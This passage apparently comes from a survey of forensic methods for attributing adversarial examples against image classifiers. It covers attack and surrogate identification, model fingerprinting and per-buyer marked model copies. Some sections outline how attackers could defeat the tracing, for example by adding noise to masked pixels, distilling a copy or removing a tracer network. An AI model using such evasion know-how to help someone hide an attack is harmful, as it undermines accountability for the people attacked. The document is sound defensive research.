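Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, treated identifying the attack as a classification problem. They attacked a ResNet-50 with FGSM, two versions of PGD and Square Attack, each at four budgets, and with an adversarial patch. This gave 17 classes, so a correct answer identified both the method and its budget. A second ResNet-50, trained on the true perturbations, identified the correct class 99.4% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

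To get the true perturbation, an investigator must subtract the clean original from the altered image. The investigator might find the original if the attacker started from a photograph on a public website, but often won't. Without the original, accuracy fell to 55% on average and varied widely between training runs.

JPEG compression recovered much of the loss. It discards fine detail, including part of the perturbation, so subtracting the compressed image from the altered one gives a rough estimate of δ. Accuracy with this estimate was 85%, but it fell to 72% when Nicholson and Emanuele added four more closely spaced budgets for l-2 PGD, which the network tended to confuse. They did not test unknown attacks or attackers who try to disguise their method.

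Goebel, Bunk and colleagues also worked without the original image in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021), and they included unaltered photographs among the possible answers. Their best technique for distinguishing attack methods counts how often each pair of values occurs in neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and a perturbation makes them differ more. A network trained on these counts distinguished unaltered, FGSM and PGD images with a mean average precision of 0.978, where 1 is perfect.

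Goebel and colleagues tested some settings that were missing from the training data, but no new type of attack. They also tried to estimate the number of PGD steps, which was 8, 12 or 16. Their three techniques had root-mean-square errors between 3.4 and 4.2 steps. Always answering 12 would give an error of 3.3 if the three numbers were equally common, so the techniques gave no useful information about the number of steps.

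*PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest of these datasets, with over 180,000 images altered using 13 attacks on three image models. Its system learns to reconstruct the clean photograph, subtracts the reconstruction from the altered image, and uses both the difference and the altered image to classify the attack. It needs clean originals only during training. It identified the attack 80.1% of the time and the attack's family (gradient-based, decision-based or universal) 84.7% of the time.

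The 80.1% average includes some easy cases. Four of the 13 attacks just add Gaussian noise, add salt-and-pepper noise, blur the image or reduce its contrast, and the system recognised them almost every time. It often confused DeepFool, NewtonFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack with one another, which all search for very small changes.

Ambati and colleagues tested their system on attacks left out of its training data, asking it only to identify each attack's family. It was right 57.2% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. The system was more accurate with unfamiliar surrogates than with unfamiliar attacks. After training only on attacks against ResNet-50, it identified the method for 75% of new images attacked using that model, 74% of those attacked using DenseNet-121 and 70% of those attacked using Inception-v3. An investigator may therefore be able to identify a familiar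 method without knowing the surrogate.

*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) trains two networks together, one to reconstruct the clean image and the other to identify the attack. The second network's possible outputs are five attacks and "unaltered", and the paper does not test it on unknown attacks. The table compares accuracy in the three studies that measured the benefit of estimating the perturbation.

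| Study | Possible answers | Altered image alone | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Emanuele | 17 | 55% | 85% | 99% |
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 58% | 94% | 94% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 6 | 59% | 86% | 96% |
| Ambati and colleagues | 13 | 73% | 80% | Not reported |

On CIFAR-10, the estimated perturbation was as useful as the true one. Training the two networks together favours estimates of δ that preserve details useful to the second network, even if the estimates aren't exact. With these estimates, the system also recognised every unaltered CIFAR-10 photograph. It would be an excellent detector if this result held generally, but none of the attacks was designed to evade it.

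All these systems, like SEA in its normal mode, choose from the attacks they have learned, so the answer "PGD" means only that PGD fits best among those attacks.

### Model parsing

Identifying the surrogate model is harder than identifying the attack method, because the method affects every pixel directly, while the surrogate's design affects them only through the gradient. Dotter and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether an attack had used AlexNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it was right between 50% and 83% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 33% for guessing. They warned that it would probably fail if an attacker combined several models, as many query-free attackers do, because the perturbation would mix traces of them all.

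Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, went further in another DARPA-funded study, trying to identify separate properties of the surrogate, which they call the victim model. They named this task model parsing. They trained 135 convolutional networks, covering every combination of:

- five architectures (ResNet-9, ResNet-18, ResNet-20, VGG-11 and VGG-13);
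- three kernel sizes (3, 5 and 7);
- three activation functions (ReLU, tanh and ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU);
- three levels of weight sparsity, the share of weights removed from the network (0%, 37.5% and 62.5%).

They attacked these networks with seven types of attack, some in both l-2 and l-infinity versions. They then trained a small parsing network to predict the properties from the results, using attacks made from 80% of the photographs, and tested it on attacks made from the rest.

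In the main comparison, the architecture was always ResNet-9, and the parsing network predicted the other three properties. The table shows its average accuracy on CIFAR-10. Attacks with a fixed budget used an l-infinity budget of 8/255 or an l-2 budget of 0.5. Each property has three possible values, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

| Attack on the surrogate | Altered image alone | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
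|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PGD, l-infinity | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| PGD, l-2 | 53% | 83% | 99.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, l-2 | 35% | 64% | 97% |
| NES | 41% | 59% | 83% |
| Square, l-infinity | 39% | 44% | 44% |

The parsing network did well when it had the true perturbation from an attack that used the gradient. NES only estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. Square tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using the gradient, which explains why even its true perturbations reveal little. Query-free attackers can compute their surrogate's gradient directly, so the first four rows are the most relevant to them.

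**Estimating the perturbation.** The middle column uses a second network, g, adapted from one that removes noise from photographs. It receives the altered image x′ and estimates δ, which it passes to the parsing network. The two networks train together to minimise

average of |g(x′) − δ| + the parsing network's loss on each property.

The first term rewards an accurate estimate, and the second rewards keeping whatever helps identify the surrogate. Training requires the clean originals because δ is unknown without them, but an investigator could then use both networks on an image whose original is missing. The estimate raised accuracy on l-infinity PGD from 67% to 83%, compared with 95% for the true perturbation.

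Yao and colleagues also trained the parsing network on all five architectures to predict all four properties. For l-infinity PGD with the estimated perturbation, it got the architecture right 85% of the time, the activation function 85%, the kernel size 88% and the sparsity 64%. It got all four right 46% of the time, compared with 0.7% (1 in 135) for guessing. With the true perturbation, it got all four right 73% of the time.

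These results are less general than they look because the training and test attacks used the same 135 networks. The parsing network may have learned to recognise each of them individually, in which case it might fail on another ResNet-9 with the same design but different random starting weights. Recognising individual networks is what an investigator wants if the attacker downloaded a well-known public model, but the results are much weaker evidence that the method would work on a surrogate the attacker trained privately.

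The parsing network did poorly on types of attack missing from its training data. Accuracy carried over best within groups of similar attacks: FGSM, l-infinity PGD and l-infinity AutoAttack; the l-2 gradient attacks; and the two attacks that estimate gradients from queries. Training on four types of attack together improved its accuracy on all the others except Square.

Accuracy also dropped rapidly on unfamiliar architectures, with a smaller drop when the perturbation budget differed. Changing the number or size of PGD steps between training and testing mattered less, and accuracy with the true perturbation stayed above 88% in those tests.

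An investigator who trained on examples from many attacks and architectures would still have to guess roughly what the attacker did. The 135 networks are also all convolutional, while many attacks on vision-language models use CLIP encoders, some of which are transformers with a very different design.

Even a correct answer may not narrow the search much. Suppose the company from the earlier example learns that the image used to evade its filter was made using a model with ReLU and 3 by 3 kernels. Many public convolutional networks have both. If the company's own filter uses tanh, the result is evidence that the attacker didn't build the attack on the filter or any of its twelve licensed copies. If the filter uses ReLU, the result hardly helps. These properties can't distinguish between the copies in either case, because they all share the same design.

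### Attacks that transfer well are harder to trace

Yao and colleagues found signs that similarity between networks, which lets attacks transfer, also makes it harder to identify the network an attack came from. They attacked each of the 27 ResNet-9 networks, which differed in activation function, kernel size and sparsity, using l-infinity PGD with a budget of 8/255. They then tested every attack on the other networks and trained a parsing network to predict which of the 27 had produced it.

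Attacks transferred easily between networks that differed only in sparsity, and the parsing network often confused those networks with each other. Attacks built on ReLU networks transferred less well to networks with tanh or ELU, and the parsing network rarely mistook a ReLU network for a tanh or ELU one. Overall, the parsing network still chose the right network more often than any particular wrong one.

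The explanation is gradient alignment, the same quantity that determines how well a small perturbation transfers. If two models have nearly the same gradient, an attacker will produce nearly the same perturbation with either one. The perturbation will fool both models, and an investigator won't be able to tell from it which one the attacker used. Yao and colleagues compared two pairs of networks. Attacks transferred easily within one pair but not the other, and the gradients were more strongly correlated in the first.

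A further experiment measured how much each property affects transfer. The target labelled 11% of the altered images correctly when it differed from the surrogate only in sparsity, 31% when it differed only in kernel size, 50% when it differed only in activation function, and 66% when it differed in all three.

Sparsity fits the proposed relation well, since it matters least for transfer and is the hardest property to identify. Kernel size and activation function fit less well. Across all 135 networks, the parsing network identified kernel size slightly more often than activation function (98% against 95% for PGD with the true perturbation), even though attacks transferred more easily between kernel sizes than between activation functions.

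**How strong the conflict is.** An attack can transfer and still be traceable, because the two models' gradients don't have to agree everywhere. In the earlier l-infinity example, the gradient signs agreed on 60% of the target's total gradient, and the attack kept 20% of its white-box effect, which may be enough to change the label. If the signs also agreed at 60% of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, FGSM attacks built on the two models would differ at about 1,230 positions, which could give an investigator plenty of evidence. At 99% agreement, they would differ at only about 31.

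An attack transfers well if the surrogate model it was made on resembles the target, but its source is hard to identify if the surrogate resembles other models the attacker might have used. Transfer and traceability therefore conflict when the target is one of those models. For example, a company may want to know whether the attacker stole its model or used a public one, which it can't determine from the classifier's log. The more closely the public model's gradients match those of the company's model, the better an attack made on the public model transfers and the harder it is to tell which of the two the attacker used.

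Methods that improve transfer try to remove whatever is specific to one surrogate, so they could also remove evidence of how the input was made. The two that Yao and colleagues tested lowered accuracy only slightly. With the estimated perturbation, accuracy was 83.2% for ordinary PGD, 82.5% with momentum, and 81.9% with momentum and random resizing. These methods are older, though, and transfer much less often than the best recent attacks. Attacks that combine several surrogates would be a more demanding test.

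Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogate models were much harder to parse than attacks built on ordinary ones. A parsing network trained on attacks from one kind of surrogate also did poorly on attacks from the other. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarially trained models have smaller input gradients.

That explanation seems incomplete, since FGSM and l-infinity PGD use the gradient's sign but not its size. The gradients of robust models may also resemble one another more closely, which would fit the finding of Awad and colleagues that these models can make good surrogates. Yao and colleagues measured the gradients' sizes but not how similar they were across robust models.

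The evidence for a link between transfer and traceability comes from 27 small networks that share one architecture, were trained for the same task and were attacked with one method. Pruned networks may also be more alike than most models an investigator would want to tell apart. The mathematical reason for expecting a link is strong, because two models with identical gradients at every step must produce identical attacks if everything else is the same. But these experiments can't show how traceable an attack is when it is built on public ImageNet models or CLIP.

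A larger test could use the deepfake detectors that Mamede and colleagues studied. AutoAttack examples transferred best between detectors with the same backbone, so if the link holds more widely, a parsing network trained on those examples should most often confuse these detectors with each other.

### Recognising a stolen model

Model fingerprinting uses the same relation in reverse, to identify a model from known adversarial examples. A model's owner looks for adversarial examples that transfer to stolen copies of it but not to independently trained models. If the owner later suspects that an online service runs a stolen copy, they can send the service these examples and count how often it returns the expected wrong label.

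A thief may have modified the copy, for example by training it further or removing some of its weights, which moves its decision boundaries slightly. An example that only just crosses the original model's boundary may then stop working on the copy. If the example goes too far past the boundary, independent models may give the same wrong label.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, turn this into limits on how far to go. They start with a photograph that the owner's model classifies confidently and find the smallest perturbation that changes its label. They then multiply the perturbation by a stretch factor s, where

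1 + 2e / (c · d) < s < m / (2L · d).

Here d is the length of the smallest perturbation, and c is how quickly the owner's model favours the new label beyond the boundary. The number e is the most that a thief's modifications change any of the model's raw scores. For independent models, m is the correct label's smallest lead on the original photograph, and L limits how fast their scores can change with distance.

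The left side makes the wrong label's lead large enough to survive the thief's changes. The right side limits transfer by stopping the perturbation from overcoming the correct label's lead in independent models. If d = 0.5, c = 4, e = 0.3, m = 6 and L = 3, the stretch factor must be between 1.3 and 2. If the thief changed the scores more, so that e = 1.2, the lower limit would rise to 2.2 and no stretch factor would work.

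The owner can't examine every possible stolen or independent model, so Yang and colleagues estimate the limits from six models of each kind. Setting these close to the worst values left no usable examples, so they relaxed the limits. Some fingerprints may therefore transfer to independent models.

The test covered 120 modified copies and 120 independent models for CIFAR-10. A randomly chosen copy matched more of the fingerprints than a randomly chosen independent model 95.7% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The figure was only 75.6% for copies made by distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the stolen one. The new network learns to give similar answers but may not reproduce the exact boundaries the fingerprints depend on.

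*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places its examples near a point where the regions for all the labels meet. With ten labels, for instance, the owner's model might give one label a probability of 40% and each of the others about 7%. That label is clearly the most likely, but the image is still close to every boundary, where independently trained models tend to differ. The method groups several such images into one fingerprint and keeps the groups that best separate known copies from independent models. On the same measure, its scores ranged from 85% to 96% across five sets of images and three model designs.

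These results are encouraging for owners, but they don't mean an investigator could trace a single attack equally well. The owner chooses examples that transfer poorly to independent models, and Geng and colleagues send 200 of them to each suspect model. An investigator has one image, which a query-free attacker designed to work on a model other than the surrogate. The owner can improve the investigator's chances only by preparing before the attack, for example by marking each copy of the model.

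## Tracing an attack to one of several marked copies of a model

A seller who gives each buyer a slightly different copy of a model can shape the surrogate that a future attacker will use. A malicious buyer may build an adversarial example on their own copy and use it against another buyer's. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who works out how to alter a road sign by testing it on their own self-driving car, then waits for other cars to pass. The victim's car encounters the sign once and has no record of the queries used to design it, but the pattern on the sign may carry a mark of the copy it came from.

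Tracing is easier here than in the previous section because the seller knows every candidate copy and made them differ on purpose. But attacking is also easier, because the copies usually share an architecture and training data. If they were identical, every attack that worked on one would work on all of them.

Most of this research assumes that buyers can query their copy but cannot see its parameters, because the copy runs on the seller's server or inside sealed hardware. If the copy runs on the server, the seller's logs may contain the attacker's queries, so marks are most useful for copies that run on buyers' devices.

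### Keys that limit a network's activations

*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives each copy a secret key. Part of the key is a rule that each activation a should satisfy, such as 2a² + 3a + 5 < 6. If a is not negative, this rule keeps it below about 0.28. Training penalises activations that break the rule, so ordinary images rarely break it. An attack built on a copy with another key may break it and set off an alarm. The key also sets random constants that scale each layer's outputs, which makes the copies' gradients differ.

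The alarm mainly detects large changes. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate below 1%, it caught more than 95% of Carlini–Wagner attacks built on another copy, but only about 0.3% of PGD attacks, which cut the model's accuracy from 94% to 61%.

In a small test of tracing, Shumailov and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 5,000 adversarial images to identify which of four keys each came from. It was right for 72% of 10,000 new FGSM images, compared with 25% for guessing. It recognised about 90% of the images from each of the two most distinctive keys, but only 35% of those from the rule 2a² + 4a + 5 < 6. That rule keeps activations below about 0.22, so it is nearly the same as the first rule. When the images came from three different attacks, overall accuracy fell to 40%.

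Training a separate network for every device is also expensive. Shumailov and colleagues consider it impractical for products that cost a few dollars and suggest dividing such devices into several dozen families, each with its own key. Tracing an attack would then identify a family of devices rather than one buyer.

### Attractors

Zhang and colleagues avoid the retraining. They take one trained model M and add a small component Rᵢ with different secret settings for each buyer i:

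Mᵢ(x) = M(x) + Rᵢ(x), rescaled so that the scores add up to 1.

In the version that worked best, Rᵢ compares the image with several secret patterns for each label, and its scores rise and fall steeply as the image changes. These peaks and dips are called attractors because an attack that follows the gradient moves toward a nearby one. Another copy has attractors in different places, so the same change has little effect on it.

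Attractors reduce the gradient alignment in the earlier formula for transfer. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between two copies' gradients was close to 0. HopSkipJump attacks that succeeded on one copy fooled a second copy 2.5% of the time, compared with 5.8% for copies trained separately from scratch. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.3% to 94.5%. Each new copy needed 2 kilobytes of storage and no training, while training a separate copy took about an hour.

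These experiments measured how well attractors block attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a seller who records each copy's attractors could also trace attacks, but they leave this to future work.

### Random masks

In *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (2023), Cheng, Min and colleagues mark each copy with a random mask, a fixed set of pixel values that the copy sets to zero before it processes an image. The copy's output cannot depend on those values, so its gradient with respect to them is zero and a gradient attack does not change them. The copies share all but the first few layers, so the seller retrains only those layers for each mask.

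If the investigator has the original photograph, they can subtract it to get the perturbation δ and compute a score for each copy:

sᵢ = average size of δ at the positions that copy i masks.

Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024) call this the innocence score in *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, which extends the method. The copy with the lowest score is the suspect. Suppose an image has six pixels and the perturbation is (0.03, 0, −0.02, 0, 0.03, 0.01). Copy A masks the second and fourth pixels, copy B the first and fourth, and copy C the third and sixth. Their scores are 0, 0.015 and 0.015, so the investigator suspects A.

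Attacks that estimate the gradient from queries also change the masked pixels somewhat. The code released with *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* also rules out any copy that the image does not fool, and favours copies that still give the correct label a fairly high probability. Favouring these copies probably helps because the code's demonstration attack stops as soon as the copy it is attacking changes its answer, which leaves the image just past that copy's decision boundary.

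Without the original photograph, the investigator cannot compute the perturbation δ, so the code runs each copy's network with its own mask and with every other copy's mask. It favours the copy whose confidence with its own mask is lowest relative to its confidence with the other masks. This probably works because the image sits near the source copy's decision boundary, and swapping the mask leaves it farther from the boundary. If so, the evidence would be weaker when attackers push an image well past the boundary, as they often do to help it transfer to other models.

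Hu and colleagues tested the innocence score on ten copies, with masks covering about half of all pixel values. They used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images, with two architectures and two query-based attacks. Among adversarial examples that also fooled at least one other copy, the score identified the source copy 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The masks lowered the copies' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 89.7% for ResNet-18 and from 91.0% to 80.9% for VGG-16.

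The attacker also has an obvious countermeasure, which Hu and colleagues did not test. Changing a masked pixel does not affect the attacker's own copy, so the attacker can add random noise wherever the perturbation is small. The masked pixels would then look like the rest, without weakening the attack on that copy.

### A separate tracer network

Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, mark the model's scores instead of its pixels. Copy i adds the outputs of a shared classifier C and a small tracer network Tᵢ:

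Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α · Tᵢ(x)

where α sets the tracer's weight. Fang and colleagues train one tracer to change its outputs sharply when an image changes slightly. It is therefore easier to attack than C, and an attack on the combined model tends to work largely through the tracer. Each buyer gets the same tracer with its outputs in a different order.

To trace an image, the investigator takes the two labels that each copy ranks highest for it. The first is probably the wrong label the attacker produced, and the second is probably the correct one. The copy's score is the tracer's output for the first label minus its output for the second. The investigator identifies the copy with the highest score as the source.

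Suppose somebody has altered a picture of a cat to pass as a deer, and the tracer's outputs for it are 0.9, −0.6, 0.1 and −0.2. Three copies assign these outputs to labels in different orders:

| Copy | Deer | Cat | Dog | Ship | Deer minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

The tracer strongly favours "deer" over "cat" only in copy A, which is the result an attack on that copy would have produced. The investigator doesn't need the original photograph.

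Fang and colleagues tested five copies with four query-based attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. They traced 90% to 98% of attacks with α = 0.15 and 70% to 97% with α = 0.05, depending on the attack, dataset and architecture.

These figures include attacks that fooled only the copy they came from. Such attacks harm no other buyer, and the method traced all of them in the experiment that reports them separately. The table gives the results for the rest, out of 1,000 attacks in each row, on ResNet-18 copies for CIFAR-10. QEBA is similar to HopSkipJump but needs fewer queries.

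| Attack | α | Fooled another copy | Traced correctly | Traced to the wrong copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.05 | 686 | 638 (93%) | 48 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.10 | 254 | 229 (90%) | 25 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.15 | 108 | 81 (75%) | 27 |
| QEBA | 0.05 | 308 | 252 (82%) | 56 |
| QEBA | 0.10 | 318 | 289 (91%) | 29 |
| QEBA | 0.15 | 342 | 322 (94%) | 20 |

For HopSkipJump with α = 0.15, tracing was 97.3% accurate overall, but only 75% accurate for attacks that also worked on other buyers' copies. A seller might still prefer this setting to α = 0.05, because far fewer attacks worked on other copies and fewer of those were traced to the wrong buyer.

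### How different the copies can be

A larger α makes the copies easier to tell apart but gives the tracer more influence over ordinary answers. At α = 0.15, the tracer can raise or lower each label's score by at most 0.15, so it can change one label's lead over another by at most 0.30. Any image that C labels with a lead of more than 0.30 gets the same label from every copy. C usually labels ordinary images with a large lead, which explains why the tracer lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in every test.

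The seller also needs enough distinct copies. Fang and colleagues choose the orders so that any two copies have at most one output in the same position. With K labels, this allows K(K − 1) copies, or 90 for CIFAR-10 and 9,900 for mini-ImageNet. They suggest scrambling the tracer's input to make more.

Tracing becomes harder as copies multiply, because each additional innocent copy has a chance of scoring higher than the source. Fang and colleagues found that innocent copies' scores all follow nearly the same distribution. If these scores are also independent, then for m copies

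tracing accuracy = average of F(s)ᵐ⁻¹,

where s is the source's score and F(s) is the probability that one innocent copy scores lower. With ten copies of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, accuracy was still above 96%.

The experiments did not include all 90 possible copies, but the formula gives a rough estimate. If every attack left an equally strong mark, accuracy would fall from 96% to about 67% (0.96 raised to the power 89/9). If a few weak marks caused most of the errors, accuracy would fall less. A seller with thousands of customers would need much better separation than these experiments establish.

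### Buyers who combine their copies

Two buyers can collude by looking for a perturbation that fools both of their copies. Because the marks differ, it tends to rely on what the copies share, which also helps it fool a third copy. When Fang and colleagues simulated this with two of six copies, tracing accuracy fell from 98% to 50%. They don't specify whether naming one of the two colluders counts as a success.

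Accuracy returned to 97.5% when they also gave every copy a different main classifier, trained so that the classifiers' gradients pointed in different directions. The method then loses much of its efficiency, because the seller has to train a separate classifier for each copy. Zhang and colleagues note that the computation needed to train models jointly to differ grows with the square of the number of models, and that earlier experiments of this kind used only two and six models.

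Hu and colleagues designed their masks to identify attackers who collude. In their tests, the colluders each attack their own copy and then combine the results pixel by pixel, for example by averaging. A pixel that both copies mask should still have changed very little. The investigator therefore computes an innocence score for every pair of copies, using only the pixels that both mask, and accuses the pair with the lowest score.

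With ten copies there are 45 possible pairs, so guessing would find the right pair 2% of the time. Averaged over six ways of combining the images, the method identified both colluders in 56% to 85% of cases, depending on the attack, the images and the architecture. It did worse with three colluders and better when the investigator had several adversarial images from the same group. The investigator must have the original photograph and know how many buyers colluded.

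The masks are so large because they need to resist collusion. If each copy masks half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, two copies share about 768 masked values, and three share about 384. If each copy masks only 100 values, the default in the code released with the original method, two copies share about three. Smaller masks should reduce accuracy less, but they leave almost no shared values for identifying a pair of colluding copies.

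For attractors, researchers have tested whether collusion makes attacks succeed but not whether it prevents tracing. In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023) found that when the attractors had a fixed weight, the attack success rate against another buyer's copy rose steadily with the number of colluding copies. They then varied the weight by image, giving the attractors more influence where the classifier is very unsure or very confident. With this change, the same attack's success rate levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. With a different attack and up to ten copies, they could not tell whether the success rate was levelling off or still slowly rising.

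### Attacks that bypass the mark

A single buyer may also be able to remove the mark, for example by training a new network to imitate the copy's answers and building the attack on that. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested this, but there are reasons to expect it to work. A tracer is designed not to change the labels of ordinary images, so a network trained only on those labels would learn little of it. A network that imitates a masked copy has no mask of its own and may learn to use the masked pixels, because they usually resemble their neighbours.

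Research on model ownership gives some indirect evidence that marks can survive. *Seeds Don't Lie* (2022) reports that models made by retraining, distillation or transfer learning can inherit recognisable behaviour from a protected model, even when the thief tries to obscure it. For each of these methods, at least one configuration ranked a stolen model above an independent one more than 81% of the time. But, as with model fingerprinting, an owner testing for theft has far more information than an investigator with one image.

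A buyer who can read the copy's parameters may not need to imitate the copy. They could remove the tracer and attack the shared classifier directly, which should produce an attack that has no tracer mark and works on many other copies. A buyer who can see the mask knows which pixels to disguise. In the earlier example, forty people can open the hospital's licensed filter file, so these marks would protect the company only against attackers who didn't look for them.

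Attackers can also use an unrelated public model, which has no mark to remove. The tracing rules in these experiments would still attribute the attack to one of the seller's copies, because they always choose the copy with the best score. If half of the attacks on the company came from public models, and the tracer was right about 95% of the others, only 47.5% of its attributions would be correct (0.5 × 95%). None of the tracing tests above included attacks from outside the set of marked copies.

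The seller could require a minimum score before accusing anyone. In Fang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with ResNet-18, the best threshold flagged source copies at a rate 92.5 percentage points higher than innocent ones. For example, it might flag 95.5% of source copies and 3% of innocent ones. At that 3% rate, with twelve licensed copies and independent scores, an attack from a public model would still implicate at least one customer 31% of the time (1 − 0.97¹²). The real figure could be higher or lower, because the innocent scores came from attacks on other marked copies, not on unrelated models.

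Masks should handle this case better if the investigator has the original photograph. An FGSM attack built on a public model changes almost every pixel by the full budget, so no customer's masked pixels would change noticeably less than the rest. The investigator could accuse a customer only if their masked pixels changed far less than the others, although an attacker who added noise would hide the copy they used from this test too.

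Finally, a thief may build the attack on a copy stolen from an honest buyer. The tracing method would correctly lead to the buyer's copy, even though the buyer did not make the attack. None of the experiments tested this case separately. A better mark would not help, because the copy produces the same evidence whoever uses it. *Identifying Adversary Characteristics from an Observed Attack* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) proves a related result, that an observed attack does not identify the attacker without additional knowledge.

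## Does undetectability prevent attribution? The argument step by step

An investigator can use a mark to identify one copy of a model, but first has to know which image to examine. Gao and colleagues exclude transfer attacks from SEA, their system for identifying an attack from its queries, because the queries in these attacks are hard to pick out. An attacker with a surrogate model can use its gradients to compute nearly optimal inputs, so the attack may succeed within a few queries. Distinguishing those queries from ordinary ones amounts to detecting white-box adversarial examples, which Gao and colleagues consider an open problem, about as hard as building a model that withstands white-box attacks.

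Their reasoning only explains the scope of one system, but it suggests a broader argument that nobody can attribute a query-free attack at all. That argument needs five premises:

1. The attack leaves no trace of how the attacker developed it.
2. The only evidence is therefore the input itself and the operator's ordinary records.
3. Before attributing the input, an investigator must tell it apart from inputs that the model got wrong by accident.
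4. Nobody can do this reliably.
5. Even an input that everyone accepts as adversarial points to a method or a surrogate, not to a person.

Premises 1 to 4 would stop most investigations before they began. Premise 5 would limit an investigation even if it got past them.

### Attackers who come back

The first premise is true for an attacker who sends one input and never returns. But a spammer or fraudster usually wants an attack to work hundreds of times, and the repeated attempts create evidence.

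Reusing the same perturbation is the riskiest habit. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, describe universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors on most of the images an attacker adds them to. An investigator who has collected enough of these images can recover the pattern without any of the originals. If the altered images are x₁ + δ, x₂ + δ and so on up to xₙ + δ, then

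average of the altered images = average of the originals + δ.

Suppose a given pixel's value varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average of n photographs then has a standard deviation of 0.25/√n. In a single image, this natural variation is about four times as large as a perturbation of 16/255, or 0.063. In an average of 100 images, the variation falls to 0.025, and the perturbation stands out once the investigator subtracts the average of ordinary photographs.

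The recovered pattern would link the 100 incidents, but it might reveal little about the surrogate. Vassilev and colleagues note that universal perturbations tend to work across network architectures.

A more careful attacker computes a new perturbation for each photograph. The images then have only the method and the surrogate in common, but an investigator can still combine evidence from them. Suppose a parsing network is right 60% of the time about which of two surrogates the attacker used. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 images would be right about 85% of the time. Real errors probably aren't independent, because whatever misleads the network about one of this attacker's images may mislead it about the next. The investigator also has to know that the 25 images came from the same attacker, which may itself be in doubt.

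### What ordinary records add

The operator's records of a single upload may include an account, a time, a network address and a payment card, any of which could reveal more about a person than the pixels do. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who alters pictures of their own face to get past a face-recognition system. When somebody later reports a break-in, investigators can study the stored inputs to learn how it happened and use them as legal evidence. Similarly, an email provider that learns of one successful spam message can search older mail and ban the accounts involved.

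In other areas of computer security, investigators rely heavily on such records. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) discusses the US indictment of five Chinese army officers that year. Prosecutors cited the officers' use of particular domain name servers and the times their systems were active, which matched business hours in Shanghai, with breaks for lunch, nights and weekends. But investigators need many events to infer someone's working hours, and a query-free attacker may leave only one timestamp.

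Records also describe the sender, who may have used a stolen account or passed on an image that somebody else made. Every honest upload has an account and a time too. The second premise is therefore true, but it doesn't make attribution hopeless, because the records may well be enough once somebody has identified the adversarial image.

### Harm that exposes the input

Investigations often begin with damage, rather than with the technical judgement about the input that the third premise requires. A member of staff sees the forbidden picture on the website, or an employee reports that a stranger walked through a locked door. Rid and Buchanan write that in network intrusions, the first people to learn of an incident are sometimes above the technical level, and that other intelligence can reveal an attack before any technical sign does.

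Harm shows that the model made a harmful mistake, but not that somebody caused it on purpose. The stranger at the door may just look like an employee. Whether this matters depends on what the investigator wants to identify. The police will look for the stranger in either case, and they can use witnesses and camera footage without deciding whether the picture was adversarial. Someone who wants to identify the attack method or the surrogate does have to decide that, because an accidental mistake involves neither. The third premise is therefore true of technical attribution but not of finding a person.

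Sometimes an investigator can identify an attack without a trained detector, by finding the original photograph and subtracting it from the suspect image. A difference of exactly eight intensity levels, up or down, at almost every pixel is very hard to explain except as an attack like FGSM, because compression and resizing change many pixels by varying amounts. The result is much less clear if the service compressed the image on receiving it.

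Harm also reveals only some attacks. The staff may never see a picture that gets past the filter into a private group. In another of Gao and colleagues' examples, an attacker alters a medical image to produce a false diagnosis and uses the diagnosis to deceive people, who may have no reason to doubt it. Gao and colleagues point out that an attack nobody finds has usually caused no noticeable damage. But it may instead have caused damage that people blame on something else.

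### The investigator moves last

The fourth premise relies on the long record of broken detectors and on Tramèr's theorem. In both, the defender chooses a detector first, and the attacker then looks for an input that evades it.

An investigation reverses this order, so Gao and colleagues expect a fixed query trace to favour the investigator. They consider a forensic system broken only if it can't recover anything meaningful even after adapting to the attack.

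The same reasoning applies to one stored image. The investigator can spend a week of computing time on it, whereas a detector on a busy website has a fraction of a second. The investigator can also try methods invented after the attack, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to evade future tests as well as present ones.

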